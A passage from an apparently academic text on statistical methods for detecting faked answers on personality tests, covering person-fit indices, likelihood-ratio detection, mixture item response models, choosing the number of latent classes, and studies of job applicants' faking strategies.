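Faking is uneven partly because the best answer is not always the most extreme one. In *When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ*, Kleinbub and Seitz (2026) note that the most desirable answer to many items is moderate, or even the middle of the scale, and that people disagree about what is desirable. They cite a study in which students pretended to apply for a psychology degree. Psychology students made themselves look less neurotic than they were, while students of other subjects made themselves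 look more neurotic.

### Uneven faking can make a pattern fit worse or better

The six-item test can illustrate both outcomes if we treat its items as statements about conscientiousness. The "easy" items are statements most people endorse, such as "I keep most of my promises," and the "hard" ones are statements few people endorse, such as "I never leave a task unfinished." The table compares an honest respondent at trait level 0 with three fakers at the same level, who each shift by 2 on some or all items. The slope is the average change in the log-odds of endorsement per unit of difficulty. The last column gives the chance that lz is below −1.65 if the respondent endorses four statements.

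| | Chance of endorsing items 1 to 6 | Slope | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | .88, .73, .62, .38, .27, .12 | −1 | 3.1% |
| Fakes all six items | .98, .95, .92, .82, .73, .50 | −1 | 3.1% |
| Fakes only the hard items | .88, .73, .62, .82, .73, .50 | −0.33 | 18.5% |
| Fakes only the easy items | .98, .95, .92, .38, .27, .12 | −1.67 | 0.4% |

Someone who fakes all six items is as likely to be flagged as an honest respondent with the same score. Faking only the hard items makes a flag six times as likely, because such a respondent often claims rare virtues while admitting to common faults. Faking only the easy items makes a flag much less likely than for an honest respondent, because the answers follow the order of difficulty more closely than the model predicts. An applicant who denies ordinary faults but does not claim to be exceptional would therefore have an lz value that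 makes them look unusually trustworthy.

The slope in the table is the basis of a method by LaHuis and Copeland (2009), in *Investigating Faking Using a Multilevel Logistic Regression Approach to Measuring Person Fit*. They first estimate item difficulties and trait levels with a two-parameter model and then fit a regression for each person j:

log-odds of endorsing item i = b0j + b1j × difficulty of item i

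An honest person's slope b1j should be clearly negative, and a less negative slope may indicate faking. A short test gives only a rough estimate of one person's slope, so the method fits everyone's regression in one multilevel model. The researcher can then test whether slopes differ between people and whether some characteristic, such as being a job applicant, explains the differences. LaHuis and Copeland demonstrated this on one questionnaire with two answer options per item and another with more than two.

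Day (2008), in *Item and Person Characteristics as Predictors of Faking*, applied the method to 507 applicants for jobs at a customer call centre and 302 current employees. On the extraversion and openness scales, people appeared to fake more on items whose purpose was obvious and on items whose answers would be hard to verify. They also appeared to fake more on items with little relevance to the job, the opposite of what Day expected. On the conscientiousness scale, none of these features made a significant difference.

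The applicants' answers fitted the model better than the employees' did, which also contradicted expectations. If poor fit indicated faking, the employees would be the likelier fakers, although they had less reason to fake. The applicants may have paid more attention. But according to the table, people who fake mainly the easy items should also fit the model better, so the result does not show that the applicants were more honest.

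### Detection studies with instructed fakers

Researchers usually measure detection rates for faking by telling some participants to fake. Zickar and Drasgow used data from American Army recruits who took a personality inventory under one of three sets of instructions. The main analysis included 291 recruits told to answer honestly, 550 told to make themselves look good, and 491 told to make themselves look good and also coached with feedback on three practice items. The uncoached fakers scored about half a standard deviation higher than the honest group, and the coached fakers about a full standard deviation higher.

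The detection method used a likelihood ratio to compare a model of honest answers with a model of faked ones. The honest model was a two-parameter model based on 3,000 other recruits. The faking model assumed a trait shift of 0.5 on fakeable items and no shift on the rest. Shifts of other sizes gave almost the same results. Zickar and Drasgow counted an item as fakeable if its average score differed significantly between 55 coached fakers and 32 honest recruits, whom they left out of the main analysis. On average, 41 percent of a scale's items met this criterion.

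That figure is not direct evidence of uneven faking, because a pure trait shift also changes some items' averages more than others, and with so few people many real differences would not reach significance. But the index can work with an imperfect list. It measures whether a person endorses the listed items more often than their other answers would suggest, and lz cannot use this information.

The table gives the percentage of fakers detected by the index, averaged over pairs of scales, and by the inventory's own 13-item social desirability scale.

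| | Coached, 5% false positives | Coached, 0.5% false positives | Uncoached, 5% false positives | Uncoached, 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio index | 53 | 30 | 26 | 9 |
| Social desirability scale | 62 | 14 | 28 | 1 |

The index did better than the social desirability scale at low false-positive rates but slightly worse at higher ones. The scale overtook it between false-positive rates of 1 and 2 percent for coached fakers, and between 4 and 5 percent for uncoached fakers. Zickar and Drasgow suggest that the index may suit organisations for which a false accusation is very damaging. However, 0.5 percent of 291 honest recruits is only one or two people, so the largest differences in the table depend on how those few happened to score.

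The 5 percent results are firmer, and they suggest that the response patterns held information. Under the same normal-distribution assumptions, and with the typical correlation of .52 between the scales, a cut-off on the sum of two scale scores would catch about 31 percent of the coached fakers and 14 percent of the uncoached, whereas the index caught 53 and 26 percent. If faking had only shifted the recruits' trait levels, the index could have improved little on the cut-off, so at least some of them probably faked unevenly.

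Even so, Zickar and Drasgow considered both methods too weak for most practical uses. The index did worst on the two scales with the fewest fakeable items, one of which had only three out of 20. They expected faking to be hard to detect on a scale with too many fakeable items as well, because there would be no unfaked answers to compare with the inflated ones.

Ferrando and Chico compared person-fit indices with detection scales in a 2001 article, and Ferrando later developed another optimal index for faking with Anguiano-Carrasco. In a Korean master's thesis, Jang (2020) tested this index on simulated data in which 20 or 50 percent of the items were easy to fake. The index had fewer false positives and higher detection rates when the test was longer and when more of the items were fakeable. These results agree with the Army results for scales with few fakeable items, but Jang did not test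 scales where nearly all the items are fakeable.

General-purpose statistics don't use a list of fakeable items. In *Using Appropriateness Measurement to Detect Realistic Faking of Personality Tests*, Holt (2002) tested two popular indices, Z3 (another name for lz) and F2, on people told to answer honestly or to fake. The two groups' average scores differed, but neither index separated honest respondents from fakers. The trait-shift argument predicts this result, though a mixture of people who fake hard items and people who fake easy ones could also produce it, because their effects on fit would partly cancel.

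### How applicants differ from instructed fakers

In an experiment, everyone in the faking group gets the same instruction and has nothing to lose by exaggerating or being caught. The Army recruits, for example, knew that their answers would not affect their careers. According to Seitz and Ulitzsch, applicants for a real job want to impress the employer, but they also want to be believable and to stay true to themselves. They have no reason to lie where the honest answer is already a good one, and they may not bother to fake on items that seem irrelevant to the job.

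Response times suggest that people told to fake in experiments and real applicants also answer in different ways. Participants who only have to look good can choose the most desirable answer without considering what they are really like, and several experiments found that this is faster than answering honestly. Among the police applicants, answers that the model attributed to desirability alone took a median of 4.7 seconds, and honest answers took 5.9 seconds. Answers that combined the two, as when someone recalls the truth and then improves on it, took 6.5 seconds. Seitz and Ulitzsch argue that instructed faking corresponds only to the fast kind. Experiments may therefore reveal little about applicants who start from an honest answer and adjust it.

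It is hard to say whether applicants are easier to detect when they fake everything or only where it helps them. Selective fakers should leave more uneven response patterns, but they may also fake less, and in the Army study, the fakers with smaller score increases were much harder to detect.

Estimates of how many applicants fake vary with the method. Seitz and Ulitzsch cite a review that put the figure at roughly 30 percent, give or take 10. Seitz and colleagues cite a survey estimating that 32 percent of American job applicants exaggerate their positive qualities. The survey used a randomised response technique, in which chance partly determines each answer so that no reply reveals what the person did. Seitz and colleagues also cite a study that retested applicants anonymously and found that 30 to 50 percent had scored significantly higher when applying. Zickar and Drasgow, however, mention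 earlier Army research in which applicants scored about the same as people with no reason to distort their answers.

A flag is far more likely to be correct when about 30 percent of applicants fake than when 2 percent of exam candidates cheat. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants fake, and the index performs as it did for uncoached recruits at a 5 percent false-positive rate. It would flag 78 fakers and 35 honest applicants, so 69 percent of the flags would be correct. But if an employer rejected all 113, 222 of the remaining 887 applicants would still be fakers, a drop from 30 to only 25 percent.

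## How mixture item response models sort respondents into classes

The likelihood-ratio index in the Army study needed a list of fakeable items and a group of recruits who had answered honestly, and employers usually have neither. A mixture item response model estimates the equivalent information from the sample. The analyst assumes that respondents belong to two or more unobserved groups, called latent classes, and uses everyone's answers to estimate how large each class is, how its members respond to each item, and how likely each respondent is to belong to it.

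### Separate item parameters for each class

The ordinary Rasch model gives each item the same difficulty for everyone. Rost, in *Rasch Models in Latent Classes* (1990), relaxed this by letting the Rasch model hold within each class, with difficulties that can differ between classes. For a respondent in class g at trait level θ, the probability of endorsing or solving item i is

P_ig(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b_ig)))

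Each class also has its own distribution of trait levels, f_g(θ). The probability of a response pattern u within the class is the product of the answer probabilities, averaged over that distribution:

P(u | g) = ∫ Π_i P_ig(θ)^X_i (1 − P_ig(θ))^(1 − X_i) f_g(θ) dθ

If class g makes up a share π_g of all respondents, the probability of the pattern in the whole sample is a weighted sum over the classes:

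P(u) = Σ_g π_g P(u | g)

The mixture Rasch model lets item difficulties differ between classes. Other mixture IRT models also let the discriminations or guessing parameters differ. To fix the scale, Rost makes the difficulties in each class add up to zero, so classes can differ in which items are relatively easy but not in how easy the whole test is. Any overall difference between classes appears as a difference in their trait distributions.

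Rost's example is a ten-item physics test taken by 869 adults. The ordinary Rasch model fitted their responses badly. In the two-class solution, five theoretical items, such as knowing that a perpetual-motion machine cannot work, were relatively easy for one class, while five practical items, such as drawing a circuit for two lamps, were relatively easy for the other. The classes made up 46 and 36 percent of the sample. The model could not assign the remaining 18 percent, who had solved all the items or none, to either class.

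### The probability of belonging to a class

Once the analyst has the shares and item parameters, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a respondent with pattern u belongs to class g:

P(g | u) = π_g P(u | g) / Σ_h π_h P(u | h)

Suppose that everyone has the same trait level and 30 percent of respondents fake. A questionnaire has two desirable items, each of which honest respondents endorse with probability .5 and fakers with probability .9. It also has two neutral items, which both classes endorse equally often, so these items cancel out of the formula. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 respondents.

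| Desirable items endorsed | Honest respondents | Fakers | Probability of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 175 | 243 | 58% |
| One | 350 | 54 | 13% |
| Neither | 175 | 3 | 2% |

Analysts usually assign each respondent to the most probable class. Here, that means flagging everyone who endorses both desirable items, which flags 81 percent of the fakers and 25 percent of the honest respondents. More items of the same kind would make the classification more accurate. With ten desirable items, the same rule flags everyone who endorses at least eight, which includes 93 percent of the fakers and 5 percent of the honest respondents.

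With two classes, Bayes' rule can also be written as odds:

odds of faking = π / (1 − π) × P(u | faker) / P(u | honest)

The last ratio is the optimal index from the earlier sections, so if the estimated models are right, no other method based on the answers ranks respondents better. The class probability also accounts for the base rate, so it corresponds to a positive predictive value.

When trait levels vary, endorsing both desirable items may simply reflect a high trait level, and the neutral items become useful. Within each class, the Rasch probability of a pattern again splits into two factors, the first for the total score s:

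P(u | g) = P(s | g) × P(u | s, g)

Only the last factor depends on the item difficulties. Suppose honest respondents find all four items, two desirable and two neutral, equally easy to endorse. Fakers have nine times the odds of endorsing each desirable item, as when the probability of endorsement rises from .5 to .9. Among people who endorse exactly two items, 17 percent of honest respondents and 69 percent of fakers choose the two desirable ones. If the same proportion of each class endorses exactly two items, a respondent who chooses the two desirable ones has a 64 percent probability of being a faker, and one who chooses the two neutral ones has a 2 percent probability.

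When a respondent endorses all four items, only one response pattern gives that score, so the probability of the pattern given the score is 1 in both classes. This is why Rost could not classify people who solved all or none of the items. A version that assumes a normal trait distribution in each class can give such people a class probability, but for Rasch items that probability depends only on how common the score is in each class. Respondents who fake by endorsing every item may therefore be the hardest to classify.

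### Estimating the classes

In the example, the class shares and endorsement rates were given. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them without knowing who belongs where. Rost used the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Choose starting values for the class shares and item parameters, often at random.
2. Use Bayes' rule to compute each respondent's class probabilities, and divide the respondent between the classes accordingly. In the example, the 418 people who endorse both desirable items count as 243 fakers and 175 honest respondents.
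3. Re-estimate the shares and item parameters from these fractional counts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising.

With the correct values, the fractional counts in the example add up to 300 fakers, who make 540 of 600 possible endorsements of desirable items. The new estimates are again 30 percent and .9, so the algorithm stops.

Rost tested the algorithm on 1,800 simulated respondents in two equal groups, with the order of item difficulty reversed between them. About half of the full sample solved each item, so all ten looked equally difficult. After 50 rounds from random starting values, the algorithm had separated the groups and closely reproduced the item difficulties in each.

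Bayesian sampling is an alternative to EM. The computer draws a class for each respondent according to the current class probabilities, then draws new trait levels, item parameters and class shares given those assignments, and repeats this thousands of times. The proportion of draws that place a respondent in a class estimates the probability of membership. This proportion reflects uncertainty about the parameters, which a calculation from a single set of estimates leaves out.

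A model can reproduce the data perfectly and still describe the classes wrongly. The counts for the two desirable items are fitted equally well by a solution in which 50 percent of respondents fake, and fakers endorse each item with probability .80 and honest respondents with probability .44. Under this solution, someone who endorses both items has a 77 percent probability of faking instead of 58 percent. Adding respondents cannot show which solution is right. Adding a third desirable item would help only slightly, because the two solutions predict similar percentages of respondents endorsing all three (30.6 and 30.1 percent).

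### Classes that follow a fixed response rule

An analyst who already knows how aberrant respondents answer has less to estimate. In the hybrid model, one class follows an ordinary IRT model, while the answers in another do not depend on the trait. This amounts to a mixture Rasch model in which everyone in one class has the same trait level. In *General mixture item response models with different item response structures*, Tijmstra, Bolsinova and Jeon (2018) trace the model to work by Yamamoto in the 1980s. Researchers have used it to separate people who guess at random on multiple-choice tests from those who answer from ability, and to study tests on which some people run out of time.

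Suppose that 10 percent of respondents answer the six-item test from the earlier sections by tossing a coin for each item, and that the others follow the Rasch model at trait level 0. A coin-tosser produces any given response pattern with probability 1/64, or about .016.

| Pattern | Items passed | lz | Probability under the Rasch model | Probability of coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1.2 | .16 | 1% |
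| C | 1, 2, 4 | 0.3 | .059 | 3% |
| D | 2, 3, 6 | −2.2 | .0029 | 37% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | −4.8 | .00015 | 92% |

An analyst who flags every lz below −1.65 would flag pattern D. The hybrid model supports a more cautious classification, because honest respondents are nine times as common as coin-tossers and some honest respondents produce this pattern by chance.

Careless respondents seldom answer purely at random. In the model that Uglanova and colleagues studied, members of the careless class ignore the content, so every item has the same thresholds for them. They may still prefer certain answer categories, and an extreme preference produces a row of identical answers. The researchers simulated 500 respondents, 10 percent of them careless, on scales of 5 to 20 items. The model assigned at least 90 percent of the attentive respondents to the right class in every condition. It correctly classified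 more of the careless respondents when scales were longer, when statements were worded in both directions, and when items differed widely in how readily people agreed with them.

At the other extreme, the analyst can leave the second class almost unrestricted. *A novel CFA+EFA model to detect aberrant respondents* (Cao, Finos and colleagues, 2023) specifies which items measure which trait among non-aberrant respondents, but lets aberrant respondents' answers be related in any way that a chosen number of factors allows. The second class can then accommodate both faking and carelessness without a list of suspicious items. But it can also include honest people whose answers the main model describes poorly, so membership is weaker evidence of any particular kind of distortion.

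### How this differs from person fit

*Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees' Strategy Differences during Testing* describes new classes as forming from people whose answers the existing classes predict badly. A mixture model therefore resembles a person-fit statistic applied to a group, but it also describes how the group answers. While a low lz shows only that an answer pattern is improbable for an honest respondent, a high class probability shows that the pattern is more typical of another group, whose item parameters show how its members respond to each item.

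Pooling information across people can make classification more accurate. *Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales* reports a simulation with respondents who preferred extreme answers, middle answers or neither. An analysis that included classes classified 89 percent of respondents correctly, compared with 69 percent for one that ignored the classes and tested each person's response style separately.

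This advantage depends on many people distorting their answers in similar ways. Suppose ten of 1,000 people have response patterns that are each 100 times as probable in a class of their own as in the main class. A separate class for these ten can add at most 10 × ln 100, or 46, to the log-likelihood. But a second class in Rost's model for ten items has 18 additional parameters, and one common criterion requires an improvement of 62 to justify them. The analyst would probably settle on one class and miss all ten people, though a person-fit statistic might have flagged each of them. The problem is worse if five of them inflate one set of items and five inflate another, because each group of five may be too small to form a class.

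### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never lowers the highest attainable log-likelihood, so analysts use criteria that penalise extra parameters. They fit models with one, two, three or more classes and choose the one with the smallest value of

−2 × log-likelihood + penalty × number of parameters

Kutscher, Eid and Crayen (2019), in *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Mixed Polytomous Item Response Models*, compared five such criteria on simulated answers to five items with eleven categories each. The simulated respondents came from three classes that used the answer scale differently. The table shows how often each criterion indicated three classes when the model allowed items to differ in discrimination. The middle column shows how much the log-likelihood must rise to justify the 18 additional parameters in the ten-item example with 1,000 respondents.

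| Criterion | Penalty per parameter | Rise needed | Correct, N = 1,000 | Correct, N = 2,500 | Correct, N = 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 18 | 84% | 79% | 82% |
| AIC3 | 3 | 27 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Sample-size adjusted BIC | ln((N + 2)/24) | 34 | 9% | 98% | 100% |
| BIC | ln N | 62 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CAIC | ln N + 1 | 71 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With 2,500 respondents, BIC always gave too few classes, while AIC gave too many about a fifth of the time. With only two true classes, every criterion except AIC gave the correct number in every condition. BIC also did best in a simulation with ordinary five-point rating scales in *The Mixture Distribution Polytomous Rasch Model Used to Account for Response Styles* (Cho, 2013).

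Choosing too few classes can leave fakers undetected, while choosing too many can put honest people in a class that someone later labels "fakers". The second risk is a reason to prefer BIC, which is strict about adding classes, when class membership may lead to accusations. BIC can still select false classes if the model itself is wrong.

### Classes that do not exist

Uglanova and colleagues also simulated samples with no careless respondents, and BIC never favoured the mixture model. Their analysis assumed the correct trait distribution and item model. *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality* (Sen, 2014) tested the effect of assuming the wrong trait distribution. Sen simulated single-class samples and analysed them with models that assumed normally distributed trait levels. The table shows the percentage of 50 samples in which BIC favoured a nonexistent second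 class.

| Model, items and respondents | Normal | Skewed | Uniform | Two-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture Rasch, 10 items, 600 people | 2 | 18 | 94 | 100 |
| Mixture Rasch, 10 items, 2,000 people | 22 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixture Rasch, 28 items, 600 people | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Mixture Rasch, 28 items, 2,000 people | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixture two-parameter, 10 items, 2,000 people | 20 | 88 | 36 | 2 |
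| Mixture two-parameter, 28 items, 2,000 people | 0 | 52 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the number of classes by AIC gave worse results. Even with normally distributed traits, the mixture Rasch model on ten items produced a false class in 88 percent of samples of 600 respondents and in all samples of 2,000.

False classes appear because two normal distributions together can approximate a shape that one cannot. Larger samples make the problem worse because departures from normality become easier to detect. Sen concludes that the two-parameter and three-parameter mixtures are more robust than the mixture Rasch model. That holds for uniform and two-peaked distributions, but the two-parameter mixture did worse than the Rasch mixture when traits were skewed. The skewed case matters for clinical questionnaires, where most people may report few symptoms and a small number report many.

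One solution is to avoid assuming a distribution. Rost's original version freely estimates the frequency of each total score in each class, which requires nearly twice as many parameters. Another is to test for normality before fitting a mixture. *The generalized Hausman test for detecting non‐normality in the latent variable distribution* (Guastadisegni, Cagnone and colleagues, 2024) compares estimates that assume a normal trait distribution with estimates that allow other shapes. In its simulations, the test outperformed the alternatives under most conditions. But a significant result does not rule out fakers, because a real group of fakers can also make the overall distribution non-normal.

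A wrong item model can also produce false classes. Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011), in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, simulated a single class with items of unequal discrimination and found that the mixture Rasch model needed more than one class to fit the data. According to Sen, one highly discriminating item was enough. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, people at trait level 1 endorse it 88 percent of the time, as if it were a Rasch item with difficulty −1, and people at level −1 endorse it 12 percent of the time, as if its difficulty were 1. The item therefore seems much easier for people with high trait levels, and the model can fit this difference by adding a second class. On a personality test, that class could be mistaken for a group of people who inflate their answers to one desirable item.

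Classes can also reflect a second trait. *A Relation between a Between-item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch Model* shows that a Rasch model with several traits is equivalent to a mixture with a continuous range of classes. If a student's ability is θ₁ in algebra and θ₂ in geometry, the log-odds of solving a geometry item are

θ₂ − b = θ₁ − (b − (θ₂ − θ₁))

A student with ability θ₂ in geometry and θ₁ on the other items answers like someone with a single ability, θ₁, for whom every geometry item is easier by θ₂ − θ₁. This difference varies continuously across students, but a two-class model splits them into two groups. The same applies to faking if people vary gradually in how much they inflate desirable answers. *The Impact of Missing Data on the Dichotomous Mixture IRT Models* (Lee, 2012) found that missing answers can also produce false classes.

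Fit statistics cannot show what a class means, so researchers look for evidence beyond the answers themselves. Uglanova and colleagues applied their model to personality questionnaires completed by 2,076 people on four online platforms. On the extraversion scale, the model classified 47 percent of MTurk respondents as attentive, compared with 88 percent on Prolific, which agrees with earlier evidence of poor data quality on MTurk. However, the probability of being attentive correlated only .11 to .20 with the number of attention checks passed, perhaps partly because that number varied little: about 91 percent of people passed four or five of the five checks. These results support interpreting the inattentive class as containing careless respondents, but they are too weak to show that any particular member was careless.

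### Sample size, starting values and class labels

The EM algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a solution that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best available. Analysts therefore usually run the estimation from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Uglanova and colleagues used 25 random starts, and Kutscher and colleagues used 100. If only one start reaches the best solution and the others reach different ones, the analyst has good reason to distrust the classes.

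Class labels are arbitrary. Swapping them leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the fakers may be class 1 in one run and class 2 in the next. The labels can also switch partway through Bayesian sampling, and averaging the draws then mixes the two groups. Researchers who simulate data can match the estimated classes to the true ones, but an analyst with real data has to identify each class from its item parameters. This problem does not arise in the careless-responding model, because only the careless class has identical thresholds for all items.

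Sen and Cohen (2022), in *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors on Estimation*, simulated between 100 and 5,000 respondents on tests of 10, 30 and 50 items. For stable difficulty estimates, they recommend at least 2,000 respondents for the simplest mixture model and 3,000 for the two-parameter version. The three-parameter version required about 5,000. In a review they cite, the median sample size among 101 applications was only 1,000, and the smallest was 99. The table shows the average percentage of respondents assigned to the right class.

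| Mixture model | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 95 | 84 |
| Two-parameter | 94 | 81 |
| Three-parameter | 87 | 71 |

Test length affected classification more than sample size did, and classification was clearly worse with ten items than with thirty or fifty. In real applications, classification will often be less accurate than these figures suggest. The simulated classes differed by about 1.5 units of difficulty on the average item of the ten-item test, and Sen and Cohen started the estimation from the true parameter values. They also replaced data sets on which the estimation failed, as it often did with 500 or fewer respondents.

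A model can classify a high percentage of respondents correctly and still misclassify many members of a small class. If 10 percent of respondents fake, classifying everyone as honest is correct 90 percent of the time but misses every faker. Cho found that classification was harder when people with distorted response styles made up a small part of the sample. The model almost perfectly separated people who tend to agree with everything, but it had the most difficulty distinguishing people who prefer the middle category from ordinary respondents.

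### Classes that differ only by a trait shift

When fakers inflate every item equally, the item difficulties are the same in both classes. In Rost's model, the probability of a pattern then becomes

P(u) = P(u | s) × Σ_g π_g P(s | g)

The sum is the share of all respondents with total score s. It stays the same however those respondents are divided between the classes, so a two-class model fits no better than a one-class model, and the data cannot show how many people faked.

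An analyst who assumes that trait levels are normally distributed within each class can still obtain two classes. Suppose true trait levels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 30 percent of respondents fake their answers, raising their apparent trait levels by one unit. Even if apparent trait levels were known exactly, a respondent would be more likely to be faking than honest only above 1.35. That cut-off flags 36 percent of the fakers and 9 percent of the honest respondents.

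The division also depends on the assumed shape of the trait distribution. In Sen's simulations with a two-peaked trait, the mixture Rasch model always produced two classes, even though every respondent followed the same item model. A group of fakers with a large trait shift could produce the same two peaks, and no one could tell from the answers whether the peaks came from faking or from a naturally two-peaked trait.

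Sen and Cohen's results illustrate how easily a trait difference can be mistaken for an item difference. When the average trait levels of their two classes differed by 0.5, 0.8 or 1 unit, the error in the difficulty estimates never fell much below half that difference, even with 5,000 respondents. They conclude that greater separation between classes harms estimation. A likely alternative explanation is that the software treated both classes as having the same average trait level, so the whole trait difference appeared in one class's difficulty estimates. An analyst can avoid this by fixing the scale with items on which people have no reason to fake their answers, if such items exist.

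Faking is easier for the model to detect when it affects some items more than others. Tijmstra and colleagues describe a model of exam cheating in which every cheater gains extra ability, but only on leaked items. The other items then indicate the cheater's own level, and the leaked ones look too easy by comparison. An analyst should therefore check which items are easier to endorse in a class than in the others before labeling that class "fakers".

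## What mixture models have found in faked personality tests

Applicants do not reveal whether they faked, so a researcher who finds classes in their answers needs some other reason to call one class "fakers". Researchers have also disagreed about what to classify. Some models put each person in one class for the whole questionnaire, while others allow the same person to fake one answer and give the next honestly. A rival approach uses no classes and gives everyone a faking score.

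### One class per person

In an early application from 2004, Zickar, Gibby and Robie fitted a mixture model to personality answers from job applicants. In this model, the items discriminated equally in every class, so only their thresholds could differ between classes. They found three classes and interpreted them as honest respondents, slight fakers and extreme fakers.

Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser (2025) point out in *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* that nothing in that model ties the classes to faking. Mixture analyses of rating scales often find two classes with different distances between thresholds, and researchers usually attribute the difference to a preference for extreme answers. A class of "extreme fakers" could therefore contain people who choose extreme answers whatever the question.

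Seitz and colleagues therefore defined their classes in advance. They took them from an earlier experiment in which people thought aloud while filling in a personality test as if for a job. Some participants considered only what they were like, some only what an ideal applicant would be like, and some both. To represent desirability, the researchers asked separate groups of people to rate how desirable each answer to each statement would be for a particular job. With answers numbered 0 to 6, the probability of choosing answer k is proportional to

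exp(a·k·θ + f·d_k·η + c_k)

where θ is the trait level, η is the person's faking level, d_k is the rated desirability of the answer, and a and f are the strengths of the two influences on this item. The constant c_k allows for answers that are popular for other reasons.

Suppose raters give "agree" a desirability of 5 and "strongly agree" only 4, because it seems boastful, and that a and f are both 0.5. One more unit of the trait then multiplies the odds of "strongly agree" over "agree" by 1.65, while one more unit of faking divides them by 1.65. Items like this help separate the trait from faking. If "strongly agree" is also the most desirable answer, the trait and faking both raise the odds of choosing it, and the item helps much less.

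In the honest class, f is zero for every item, so only the traits influence the answers. In the purely faked class, a is zero, so only desirability influences them. In the edited class, both do. The table gives the estimated percentage of people in each class for three groups of German job applicants and a group of career-counselling clients.

| | Honest | Edited | Purely faked |
|---|---|---|---|
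| 3,046 applicants for a bank apprenticeship | 38.4 | 52.0 | 9.6 |
| 1,824 applicants for police training | 44.0 | 46.8 | 9.2 |
| 2,007 applicants for work as insurance agents | 27.0 | 57.4 | 15.6 |
| 306 career-counselling clients | 80.7 | 18.5 | 0.8 |

The counselling clients answered the same personality items to get advice about suitable careers, so they had a reason to be honest, and the model put four in five of them in the honest class. This is a useful check, but the clients had also chosen to seek advice and may have differed from the applicants in other ways that affect how people answer.

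Two other results are less persuasive than they look. In simulations, the model put 97 to 98 percent of people in the right class, but each simulated person followed one of the three rules exactly. Among the real applicants, the honest class scored highest on tests of integrity and intelligence, and the purely faked class scored lowest. But the model used those scores, along with the personality answers, to estimate who belonged in each class, so the link is not an independent check on the classes.

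The extra scores may have strongly affected the results. Seitz and Ulitzsch later fitted the same three classes to the same 1,824 police applicants without the integrity, motivation and intelligence scores. The purely faked class shrank from 9.2 to 4.2 percent, or from about 168 people to 77. The two analyses also differed in some technical settings, but the omitted scores are the most obvious explanation. If so, applicants' intelligence scores helped determine whether the model classed them as faking.

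### A check against known conditions

A stronger test compares the classes with what people were told to do. Seitz (2026), in *Disentangling Substantive Traits and Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, used data from 1,070 people who had responded to the same personality statements twice, once as honestly as possible and once while imagining that they were applying for a leadership position in industry, with a financial incentive to fake. He fitted the three-class model to 60 of the statements, separately for each condition.

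| | Honest | Edited | Purely faked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer honestly | 79.2% | 18.4% | 2.4% |
| Told to answer as applicants | 39.8% | 57.1% | 3.1% |

The instruction changed the class sizes. Because the same people answered in both conditions, differences between groups cannot explain the change, although they might explain the result for the counselling clients. But the comparison covers only the size of each class, so it does not show whether the people who moved into the edited class had changed their answers most.

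The model still put about a fifth of the people told to be honest in one of the two classes that involve faking. If everyone followed the instructions, flagging both classes would catch 60 percent of fakers and wrongly flag 21 percent of honest people. Among 1,000 applicants, 300 of them fakers, this would flag 181 fakers and 146 honest people, so 55 percent of the flags would be correct.

In this experiment, the purely faked class was almost useless as a basis for accusing anyone of faking. It contained 3.1 percent of the people told to act as applicants and 2.4 percent of those told to be honest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At these rates, the class would contain about 9 of the 300 fakers and 17 of the 700 honest applicants. A member would have a 36 percent chance of being a faker, compared with 30 percent for an applicant picked at random.

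Some participants probably did not follow the instructions, which would distort these figures. Honest answers in the application condition make the detection rate look too low, and self-flattering answers in the honest condition make the false-positive rate look too high. The volunteers may also have been less inclined than real applicants to ignore the truth altogether. If so, the purely faked class would be more informative in a real selection process.

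The model put 56 to 73 percent of real applicants in the edited or purely faked class, while the review cited earlier estimated that about 30 percent of applicants fake. Seitz also cites a survey that fits the model better, in which an estimated 56 percent of applicants exaggerated their good qualities and 17 percent made outright false claims. The estimates may differ partly because the edited class can include people who improved their answers only a little, whom a stricter definition of faking would leave out.

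### Faking some answers and not others

All of these models assume that a person answers every item by the same rule. Brown and Böckenholt (2022) doubt this in *Intermittent Faking of Personality Profiles in High-Stakes Assessments*, partly because of the mixed motives of real applicants described earlier. They also cite research showing that most people who cheat do so only a little, which lets them keep thinking of themselves as honest.

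In their model, each answer is either "real" or "ideal". Real answers depend on the person's traits. Ideal answers depend on what applicants think the employer wants, and people differ only in how extreme a version of this they present. The probability that person j replaces the real answer to item i with an ideal one is

P(edit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_i + E_j)))

where E_j is the person's general tendency to edit and t_i is higher for items that people edit more often. Someone with an editing tendency of 1 would replace the answer to an item with t = 0 about 73 percent of the time. If the item has little to do with the job and t is −2, the figure falls to 27 percent.

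This model offers another explanation for the "slight fakers" reported in 2004. Suppose honest answers average 3 on a five-point scale and ideal answers average 5. Someone who fakes half the answers will average 4. A model that allows only one rule per person may fit such people best by adding a class between the honest and the faked, although none of their answers was slightly faked. Brown and Böckenholt consider these intermediate classes an artefact because they doubt that anyone would deliberately present a half-good profile to get a job.

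They also show that a standard test of model fit can miss intermittent faking. They simulated 500 samples of 1,000 people who faked intermittently, and fitted a model in which each person's tendency to exaggerate is constant. The usual chi-square test rejected this wrong model in only 8.9 percent of the samples, little more than the 5 percent expected for a correct model. The test compares correlations between items across the whole sample, and the wrong model reproduced those well but predicted individuals' answers poorly. Information criteria, which use each person's answers, were better for the correct model in every sample.

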